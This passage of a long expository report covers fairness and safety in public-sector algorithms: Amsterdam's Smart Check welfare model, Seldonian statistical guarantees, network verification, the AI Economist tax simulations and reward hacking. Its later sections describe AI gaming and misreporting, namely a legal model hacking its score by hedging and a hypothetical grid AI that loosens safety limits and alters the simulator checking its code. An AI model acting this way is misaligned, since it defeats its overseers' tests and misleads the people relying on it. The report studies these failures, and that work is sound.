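Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model can treat nationalities equally and sexes equally but still treat a combination of the two badly. In a hypothetical case with 100 people in each of four groups, a model wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 non-Dutch men and 20 non-Dutch women. The false positive share is 15 per cent for men, women, Dutch applicants and non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch women are wrongly flagged twice as often as Dutch women. Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves groups too small to measure.

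### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's register lists April to July. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no human results from the same period to compare with the model's.

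The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

The model may have flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of applications that contain errors and 20 per cent of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications contain errors, it flags 450, and 78 per cent of those flags are correct. If only 7 per cent contain errors, it flags 235, and 21 per cent of those flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports thought that a higher threshold for flagging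 would easily have fixed this part of the problem.

It could not explain the reversed bias so simply, though chance may have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that about 98 women were wrongly flagged. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time. Guarantees that limit unfairness with high probability have to allow for this chance variation, which is why they need a lot of data.

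Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later told the council that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as more accurate than staff and more equal in its treatment of almost all sensitive groups.

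Stopping the pilot meant going back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that people treated the return to caseworkers as if it were not a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so.

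### Errors that nobody looked for

Every figure so far depends on labels that came from investigations. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past cases, and the city admitted that staff had some discretion in deciding what counted as worth investigating. If they judged the same mistake more harshly when a migrant made it, the model would learn the same bias.

Even perfectly fair judgements would leave a second problem, because an error enters the records only if someone investigates. Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of them with errors. Caseworkers investigate group X on slight suspicion and group Y only on strong evidence:

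| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| People investigated | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found | 90 | 60 |
| Errors per person investigated | 30% | 60% |
| Errors found per applicant | 9% | 6% |

A model trained only on investigated cases, as Smart Check was, would learn that group Y is twice as risky as group X. A model trained on all applicants, with uninvestigated applicants counted as error-free, would learn that group X is riskier. Both conclusions are false, in opposite directions, so knowing that caseworkers were biased is not enough to determine how to correct the data.

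Fairness measures calculated from such labels have the same weakness. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) recommend asking, before building a model, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure, a question they borrow from the social sciences. The city's rechecks helped with wrong flags but could not reveal errors among people whom neither the model nor a caseworker had suspected.

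Random checks would give an unbiased estimate of each group's error rate. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, describes a plan to add random checks to those that staff make in response to warning signs, and to see whether bias plays a part. Random checks also mean investigating people whom nobody suspects. If 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would burden about 970 people who had committed no fraud, and the city built Smart Check to spare such people.

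### Whether to predict at all

Some critics think that no choice of measure or better data would have rescued the project. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, who also criticised Britain's liver score, make the general argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and then making decisions about those people on the basis of the predictions. Its developers promise accuracy, efficiency and fairness, and the four researchers argue that it fails by those standards. They give seven reasons:

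- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it does not show what the decision will change.
- The outcome in the data often differs from the one that matters.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system later meets.
- Much of what happens in people's lives is not accurately predictable.
- Technical adjustments cannot remove unequal performance between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the promised savings.
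- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

They examined eight prominent systems, found that the objections applied to each, and concluded that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone deploys it. Smart Check is a borderline case under their definition, because the error it was meant to detect was already in the application. But its labels were proxies for real errors, its training data did not resemble the applications it processed, and its fairness correction did not last.

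One reply is that the alternative has to pass the same test. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) that critics should compare algorithms with the methods agencies already use, which are often crude categories that officials chose by hand. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, made a similar point about Amsterdam, where nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. This is a good reason to measure both the algorithm and the caseworkers, but it is a weak defense of Smart Check, which in the pilot was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors.

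A second reply is that some decisions do depend on a prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two other researchers give the example of taking an umbrella, where knowing whether it will rain is enough and the umbrella does not affect the rain. Choosing which applications to inspect is fairly close to this, because an inspection is useful mainly if there is an error to find. The first of the seven objections is therefore weaker here than for, say, a programme meant to help people find work, but the other six still apply.

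The city did not give up on algorithms in general. That October, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) had told its audit office that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable, citing scan cars that check whether drivers have paid for parking. Those cars look up a fact rather than estimate who is likely to have broken a rule. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applications again. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

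De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. People flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit. The labels would still be a problem, because the city has no decisions on record for people who never applied.

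## Seldonian algorithms and statistical guarantees

Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair on test data, but its bias reversed in the live pilot, and chance may explain part of the change. Before a learned model goes into use, Seldonian algorithms check whether the data provide enough evidence to rule out a specified harm. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues set out the method in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019) and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

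The user chooses the harm measure g and the tolerance δ. The algorithm must either keep g at or below zero with probability at least 1 − δ or report "no solution found", which is acceptable because it changes nothing. The user can set the limit in familiar units instead of guessing the size of a penalty, as a soft constraint requires. In one version, described on UMass' *AI Safety* page, the user types a rule such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which requires the miss rates for men and women to be within ten percentage points of each other.

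### Choosing a model and testing it

Suppose a benefits agency will accept a model only if it wrongly flags at most 10 per cent of honest claimants. Then g is the wrongful flag rate minus 0.10, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the past cases into two parts. Thomas and colleagues used 20 per cent to choose a model and 80 per cent to test it.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that is accurate and looks likely to pass the test.
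3. It runs the candidate on the second part and calculates an upper bound on g. The true value exceeds this bound with probability at most δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

The split matters because a search through many models tends to favour those that look good by luck. If 100 unacceptable models each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, about five would pass, and the algorithm might choose one of them. For the same reason, officials who get "no solution found" can't keep adjusting the model and retesting it on the same cases.

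When the algorithm finds no solution, the agency keeps its existing procedure. This is reassuring only if that procedure is acceptable, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. The result also doesn't show whether the agency needs more data or has asked for something impossible, such as satisfying conflicting fairness rules. Thomas and colleagues list explaining why no solution was found as an open problem.

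### How much data the test needs

The upper bound can come from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For m independent cases, each with a value between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true average ≤ observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With δ at 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the margin is 0.039 for 1,000 cases and 0.012 for 10,000. If the candidate model wrongly flags 7 per cent of the honest claimants tested, it fails with 1,000 cases, where the upper bound is 10.9 per cent, and passes with 10,000, where the bound is 8.2 per cent.

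For a limit that protects a particular group, only the test cases from that group count:

| Test cases from the group | Margin for one constraint | Margin for 20 constraints together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.173 | 0.245 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

A minority that makes up 5 per cent of 1,000 test cases has only 50 cases. Even a model that wrongly flagged none of them would fail the 10 per cent limit, because the upper bound on its error rate for that group would be 17.3 per cent.

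The last column divides δ by 20, so that all 20 constraints hold together with 95 per cent confidence. If each constraint had its own 5 per cent risk, the chance that at least one failed could reach 100 per cent. Small groups are a bigger problem than added constraints, which widen the margin only slowly because δ is inside a logarithm.

Comparing two groups is even harder. Thomas and colleagues pair each case from one group with a case from the other, so the smaller group limits the number of pairs. With 500 pairs, the margin for a difference between two rates is about 12 percentage points.

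Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it assumes almost nothing about the data. For the model that wrongly flagged 70 of 1,000, Student's t-test would give a margin of about 1.3 points instead of 3.9, and the model would pass. But the t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it "quasi-Seldonian". On invented data about job applicants, their algorithm needed around 300,000 cases to find a solution most of the time with Hoeffding's bound, and around 10,000 with the t-test. Smart Check had 3,400 training cases, so a city in Amsterdam's position would probably have to accept the approximate guarantee.

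### Student grades and simulated insulin

The original experiments used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, although none used the student's sex. The average errors for men and women differed by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. With a limit of 0.05 on this difference, the quasi-Seldonian versions kept it between 0.01 and 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

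A soft constraint could also reduce the gap, but its effect depended on the penalty. One penalty setting left a gap of 0.26, while a setting ten times larger left a gap of 0.04. A user would not have known in advance which setting to choose.

In a second test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian versions broke the fairness limits in fewer than 5 per cent of trials. Two other methods designed for fairness each failed under at least one definition. Some of the limits were loose. One allowed a gap of 15 percentage points between the shares of men and women predicted to do well, which many public bodies would have trouble defending.

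The other main experiment adjusted insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. A doctor sets initial ranges for two numbers that determine the dose before a meal, and the algorithm can choose among 27 narrower ranges. The experiment counted any increase in low blood sugar, compared with the doctor's ranges, as harm. Over 200 trials on one simulated adult, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose a range that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found an improvement after a month of data, and always did after about five months. A standard algorithm often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, even though its objective penalised this.

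The quasi-Seldonian algorithm increased the time patients spent with high blood sugar, which its constraint did not cover. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm found no solution in any trial. Each of the 27 ranges either increased high blood sugar or did worse on the main objective. In this case, "no solution found" reflected a real conflict between two medical goals, which a doctor would have to resolve.

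### When the population changes

The guarantee can fail under distribution shift. Suppose a model wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest claimants in group A and 12 per cent in group B. If group B makes up a fifth of honest claimants, the overall rate is 5.6 per cent, which is within a 7 per cent limit. If group B's share rises to half, the overall rate rises to 8 per cent and exceeds the limit, even though the model has not changed.

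*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that gives more weight to groups that will become more common. If the agency knows only that group B's share will be between 20 and 40 per cent, the algorithm tests the worst mix in that range. Here the worst mix gives 7.2 per cent, so the model fails the test before the population changes. In experiments on US census data and the Brazilian student records, models trained this way stayed within the limits after such shifts, while models from earlier methods sometimes did not.

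Giguere and colleagues created the shifts themselves by resampling the data, so their assumptions held exactly. The main assumption is that only the groups' shares change, while the people within each group remain similar. A recession could violate this assumption by bringing in claimants with more complicated work histories.

The choice of harm measure also affects how long a guarantee lasts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers what happens when base rates change differently across groups. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of applications with errors and 10 per cent of those without, in both groups. If both groups have a base rate of 20 per cent, it flags 22 per cent of each. If one group's base rate rises to 40 per cent, it flags 34 per cent of that group. Statistical parity then fails, but the false positive rates are still equal. The paper proves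 that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy statistical parity under two different sets of base rates. It also shows how to estimate the new gaps without new labels, so an agency could adjust its thresholds before investigators have checked any of the new cases.

### Effects that appear years later

A decision can look fair when an agency makes it and still leave people worse off later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that wants to know how its loan decisions affect applicants' savings two years afterwards. The bank's past data show the effects of its old model, but it needs to know what effects a new one would have.

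They solve this by reweighting past outcomes. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50 per cent of the time and the new model would approve them 80 per cent of the time, each past approval counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each past refusal 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The weighted average estimates the savings under the new model, and the algorithm then applies the usual test.

This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision that the new one would make. A benefits rule that always refuses a certain kind of applicant produces no evidence about what approval would have done for them. An agency could collect that evidence by approving some applicants at random, but the law may require it to treat identical cases alike.

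Weber and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for long-term outcomes leaves more time for the world to change. They also assume that a decision has the same effects whichever model makes it. If a job centre sends 50 people on a welding course, most may find work, but if a new model sends 5,000, there may not be enough jobs for them.

### New uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent research extends the method to new kinds of systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same split and test when training language models. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

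Seldonian guarantees can also be extended to data that many agencies share, which could help governments. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) presents a method that transforms people's records so that, with high confidence, no model trained on them can exceed a chosen statistical parity gap. One department could then release data without checking every later model. However, if there is too little data for the chosen limits, it may be impossible for any algorithm to provide this guarantee and still be useful.

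*SMC-ES* (2026) designs controllers for physical systems. The exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, so the paper offers a statistical guarantee instead. With confidence 1 − δ, the controller will break the safety rules or fall below a declared level of performance in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. For example, 299 independent simulated runs without a failure are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fixed controller fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. The guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

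Agencies often buy their models, and Prinster and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else trained. An agency could still run the final test on a purchased model if the vendor had never seen the test cases. That would let the agency accept or reject the model but not repair it.

### Proving properties of a trained network

Another approach is to prove something about the trained model itself. A neural network is a large formula built from simple units, called neurons, each of which combines its inputs using learned weights. For a model f that scores people for help, an agency might require:

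if x′ is the same as x except that need is higher, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

This property is called monotonicity. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulations require it in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. The paper proves that checking monotonicity is as hard as checking that small changes to the input cannot change the output much, so existing solvers for that problem can also check monotonicity.

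The difficulty of verifying a neural network depends on the type of neuron. A common type outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network reduces to a linear formula once the set of neurons that output zero is fixed. Each extra neuron can double the number of possible sets, and 20 neurons allow about a million, though solvers can usually rule out most of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools have handled image networks with millions of weights, but mostly to show that small changes to a single image do not change its classification. A model with about 15 inputs, like Amsterdam's, could be small enough to verify for every possible applicant.

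Networks with smooth, S-shaped neurons are much harder to check exactly. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a method for them that uses a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the score's slope with respect to need is 0.2 at some point, and the slope can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then the slope stays positive within a distance of 0.4 from that point. The method covers the possible inputs with such regions, but the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of input variables.

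Industrial checks can be much narrower than a proof for every input. *veriFIRE* (2026) tests whether a wildfire detector responds consistently as a fire intensifies. Each query covers a range of intensities for one fire against one background. The equivalent for a benefits agency would be a proof about one claimant's file.

It is often easier to build a model that must be monotone. If a network has no negative weights and no neuron's output falls when its input rises, a higher need cannot reduce the score, however large the network is. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that these simple networks can be limited in what they represent. It proposes a design that can approximate any monotone function, though the design is intended for certifying control systems.

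Unlike a statistical guarantee, a proof of monotonicity stays valid when the population changes, because it covers every input. But it doesn't show that the scores are accurate or high enough, since a model that gives everyone the same score is monotone. Monotonicity guarantees only that greater recorded need won't lower the score if everything else stays the same. Someone whose health gets worse may also lose income and move house, and those changes could lower their score.

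### Assumptions that can fail

Hoeffding's bound requires independent cases, but public records often come in clusters. One investigator may misread a rule in dozens of files, and members of a household may share an error. If 1,000 test cases consist of 100 clusters of ten, with identical outcomes within each cluster, they contain only as much information as 100 independent cases, and the correct margin is 0.122 instead of 0.039.

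A wrong harm measure is more dangerous because extra data cannot correct it. An agency running a scheme like Robodebt might define harm as the share of debts that people successfully dispute. If 400 of 1,000 debts are wrong but only 20 people win a dispute, the measured rate is 2 per cent. Hoeffding's bound puts the rate below 6 per cent, so the scheme would pass a 10 per cent limit.

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not prevent harms the user never considered. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health policy in Thailand, argues that public policies often fail in ways that quantitative data do not show, for example by coercing people or demanding more than local organisations can deliver. It therefore calls for human oversight alongside the algorithm's safety checks.

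People also adapt to rules. If a model flags applicants with several registered addresses, some of those hiding income will register only one. Honest people who have moved will then make up a larger share of those flagged, and the old test results will understate the harm. Reweighting groups does not help, because people's behaviour within each group has changed.

Retraining on recent cases can help a model keep up, but each run brings a new risk of failure. With δ at 0.05, the chance of at least one unacceptable model in ten yearly runs could be as high as 50 per cent. Setting δ to 0.005 for each run would limit that chance to 5 per cent. With 1,000 fresh test cases a year, this would widen the margin from 0.039 to 0.051.

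## The AI Economist and incomplete objectives

The systems described so far apply rules that people chose, or learn a rule for one narrow kind of decision. The AI Economist instead chooses a policy, by searching for the income tax rates that maximise a social welfare function in a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), researchers at the software company Salesforce, introduced it in *The AI Economist*. They published a revised version under the same main title in *Science Advances* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022).

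### Workers and a planner that learn together

In the simulation, four or ten workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill, and every action takes effort. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. At the end of each year, the workers receive equal shares of the revenue.

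The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error. Training rewards the workers for income after tax, minus effort, and rewards the planner for social welfare. Learning at both levels is unstable because the planner's tax rates change which work is worth doing, while the workers' responses change the effects of those rates. High taxes early in training can teach the workers that work is never worth the effort. The researchers therefore phased in taxes and the penalty for effort, and trained the workers under random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

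The planner's main objective was equality times productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one person has everything. For N workers:

equality = 1 − (sum of the gaps between every pair of incomes) / ((N − 1) × total income)

Suppose four workers have 100, 60, 30 and 10 coins. The gaps between the six pairs of workers add up to 300, so equality is 1 − 300/(3 × 200) = 0.5, and welfare is 0.5 × 200 = 100. A tax that leaves them with 70, 50, 35 and 25 coins cuts total income to 180 but raises equality to 0.72, so welfare rises to 130.

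Under this formula, with four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to welfare if it goes to the poorest, 1.33 if it goes to the next poorest, 0.67 if it goes to the third, and nothing if it goes to the richest. The formula doesn't include effort, so ten coins count the same whether they took an hour or a day to earn. Zheng and colleagues also tested an objective that includes effort, a sum of the workers' utilities with more weight on those who have less.

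### The gain over the Saez formula

The benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

tax rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the average weight that society puts on extra money for people earning more than z. α compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep a larger or smaller share of what they earn.

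The formula is sensitive to the elasticity, e. With G at 0.4 and α at 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 per cent. A standard regression on the simulated data estimated e at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with e at about 3. One reason for the gap is that the formula assumes people's responses do not affect each other. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income made that builder buy less wood and stone, which cut the earnings of workers far below the taxed bracket.

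In a simpler economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner found almost the same rates as the Saez formula, as theory predicts. In the full simulation, the 2020 version reported that the product of equality and productivity was 16 per cent higher under the planner than under the Saez tax. In 2022, with the best-performing elasticity in the formula, the gain was over 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten.

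These figures overstate the planner's advantage, because the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities, not equality times productivity. On that weighted sum, the planner's gain was 8 per cent with four workers and only 2 per cent with ten. In one of the ten-worker layouts, its result for equality times productivity did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary US tax schedule. The researchers also scored the planner in the same economy it had trained in, and different layouts led to quite different taxes.

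With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not give an intuitive explanation of the schedules it learned, but a finance minister would need one.

### How the simulated workers avoided tax

High earners in the simulation learned to bunch their income into some years and earn little in others. This lowers their total tax when the rate falls at higher incomes. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50.

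Nobody programmed this strategy, so its appearance is good evidence that such simulations can reveal loopholes before a tax becomes law. The planner's taxes still raised the most revenue overall. But the simulation gave workers no way to hide income, so the planner never had to deal with evasion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on the welfare function chosen and on people having no responses outside the actions modelled.

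### Tests with people and language models

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people. They recruited Americans through an online job platform, put them in groups of four and paid them according to how well they did in a simplified game without trading. The learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and significantly better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The researchers had changed the tax only by dividing its income bracket cut-offs by three, because people produced less than the simulated workers. They excluded 14 of the 125 games because output was very low, often due to connection problems or inactive players.

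The players also did things that the simulated workers had not, such as blocking each other's access to wood and stone. A tax designed for the simulated workers happened to work anyway, but real taxpayers have far more options than players in a five-minute game.

Newer systems use language models as the taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 copies of a small model invented biographies and skill levels based on US census data. One is an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy acts as the planner, reading past results and proposing new rates. Taxpayers can then have different attitudes and explain their reasons in words. This also introduces a new doubt, because a model playing an entrepreneur may reproduce what people write about taxes rather than how entrepreneurs react to them.

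In the paper's detailed results for the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93 per cent over the current US schedule, while a Saez-style search raised it by 114 per cent. The abstract nevertheless says that the planner improved on Saez taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a similar system beat the Saez tax in its own simulation.

Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Adding elections therefore did not remove the need to protect the minority.

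The evidence for these systems comes from simulations and one series of online games, not from real taxes. Zheng and colleagues state that their results are not ready for real policy. A 2021 follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for actual use.

### How an incomplete objective does harm

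The AI Economist's objective, equality times productivity, leaves out effort, and the British liver score leaves out survival after five years. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. When an AI system scores well on a proxy but badly on the real goal, computer scientists call the same problem reward hacking.

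*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal example in which researchers trained a model to score well on surface features of answers. The model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to a conclusion. Its score rose, but its answers did not become more accurate. The paper proves that avoiding an answer is the best strategy when such a score does not penalize it.

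In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective necessarily leads to bad outcomes. In a simple example, an agency divides £100 million between hospital operations, x, and home care, y. People need both, so true welfare is √(x × y), but the agency's software counts only operations.

| Operations, x | Home care, y | Proxy | True welfare |
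|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At first the proxy and true welfare rise together, so early results would seem to confirm that the software works. After 50, every further increase in the proxy reduces welfare.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level. This happens because all the goods draw on the same resources, so the optimiser can increase a counted good by reducing any omitted one that is still above its minimum.

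Whether this is harmful depends on what people value. If welfare were x + y, moving money from home care to operations would not reduce it. Their main theorem covers cases where gains in one good cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. Welfare then falls below any given level, provided the omitted good can fall far enough.

The last condition explains why legal minimums help. If the law reserved £30 million for home care, the software would stop at 70 and 30. Welfare would be 45.8, up from 40 at the start. But a legislature can set a minimum only for goods it has thought of.

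### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies could never mislead. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy then prefers the policy that is really worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. It sometimes ranks a better choice equal to a worse one, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

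The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on six days out of ten, has an average value of 0.6 by either measure. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

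In practice, almost any simplification of a public goal could therefore mislead some optimiser, though it may not. Under the definition, a single reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if both policies are absurd. For any finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxies exist, and agencies often choose from such a list.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers the definition too strict and suggests a more practical one. Given a proxy that tracks the true reward under an existing policy, hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a worse true result than that policy. By this test, the software in the budget example fails without a legal minimum and passes with one. The test requires someone to measure how well the existing policy works, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

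How hard an agency can safely optimise a proxy also depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for systems that select only the very highest-scoring cases. This selection still works if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but if extreme errors are more common, it becomes useless and can become harmful. For example, a tax office that investigated only the largest mismatches in its records might find mostly typing mistakes.

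### A lower bound on the information in a safe objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI to make it safe. In their model, the designer gives the AI a proxy and cannot change it later. The AI learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about, so they call such objectives consequentialist.

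The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An untrained robot falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, destroying almost everything people value. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, V, somewhere between the two.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

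information ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

Here v is slightly more than the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal. D grows as v gets smaller, which roughly means as safe outcomes get rarer. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. Many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to describe roughly 1/p alternatives.

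With V at 0.5 and v at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive only with more extreme numbers, like those Marklund and colleagues have in mind. For an AI that writes and runs a company's software, they treat an outcome as the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. These are rough guesses.

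One example is an AI that manages the software of an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of power cuts. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but could not list every possible trick in advance.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that which outcomes are good is unrelated to which ones the AI can reach, and that the AI knows its environment and maximises the proxy fully. A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into classes whose members have equal rewards, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a class. The authors argue that this would not help much with the software example,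 because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

These assumptions fit a narrow public system poorly. Parcoursup's software can put candidates in any order, so p is 1. With the same V and v, the bound falls to 4 bits. Legal rules also sort a vast number of outcomes into a few classes, and a quota limits what the software may do, whatever the consequences. A system that set taxes and benefits for a whole country would be closer to the model, since its results would depend on how millions of people reacted.

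A low bound does not make a public system safe. In the model, random behaviour is harmless and only great competence is dangerous, but a public system can do harm without being competent. An agency that paid benefits at random would leave people unable to pay their rent, and Robodebt did its damage by dividing annual incomes by 26 to estimate what people earned each fortnight.

### Remedies and their costs

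One remedy is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that beats the harmless baseline, under a mild condition. The AI maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the baseline policy

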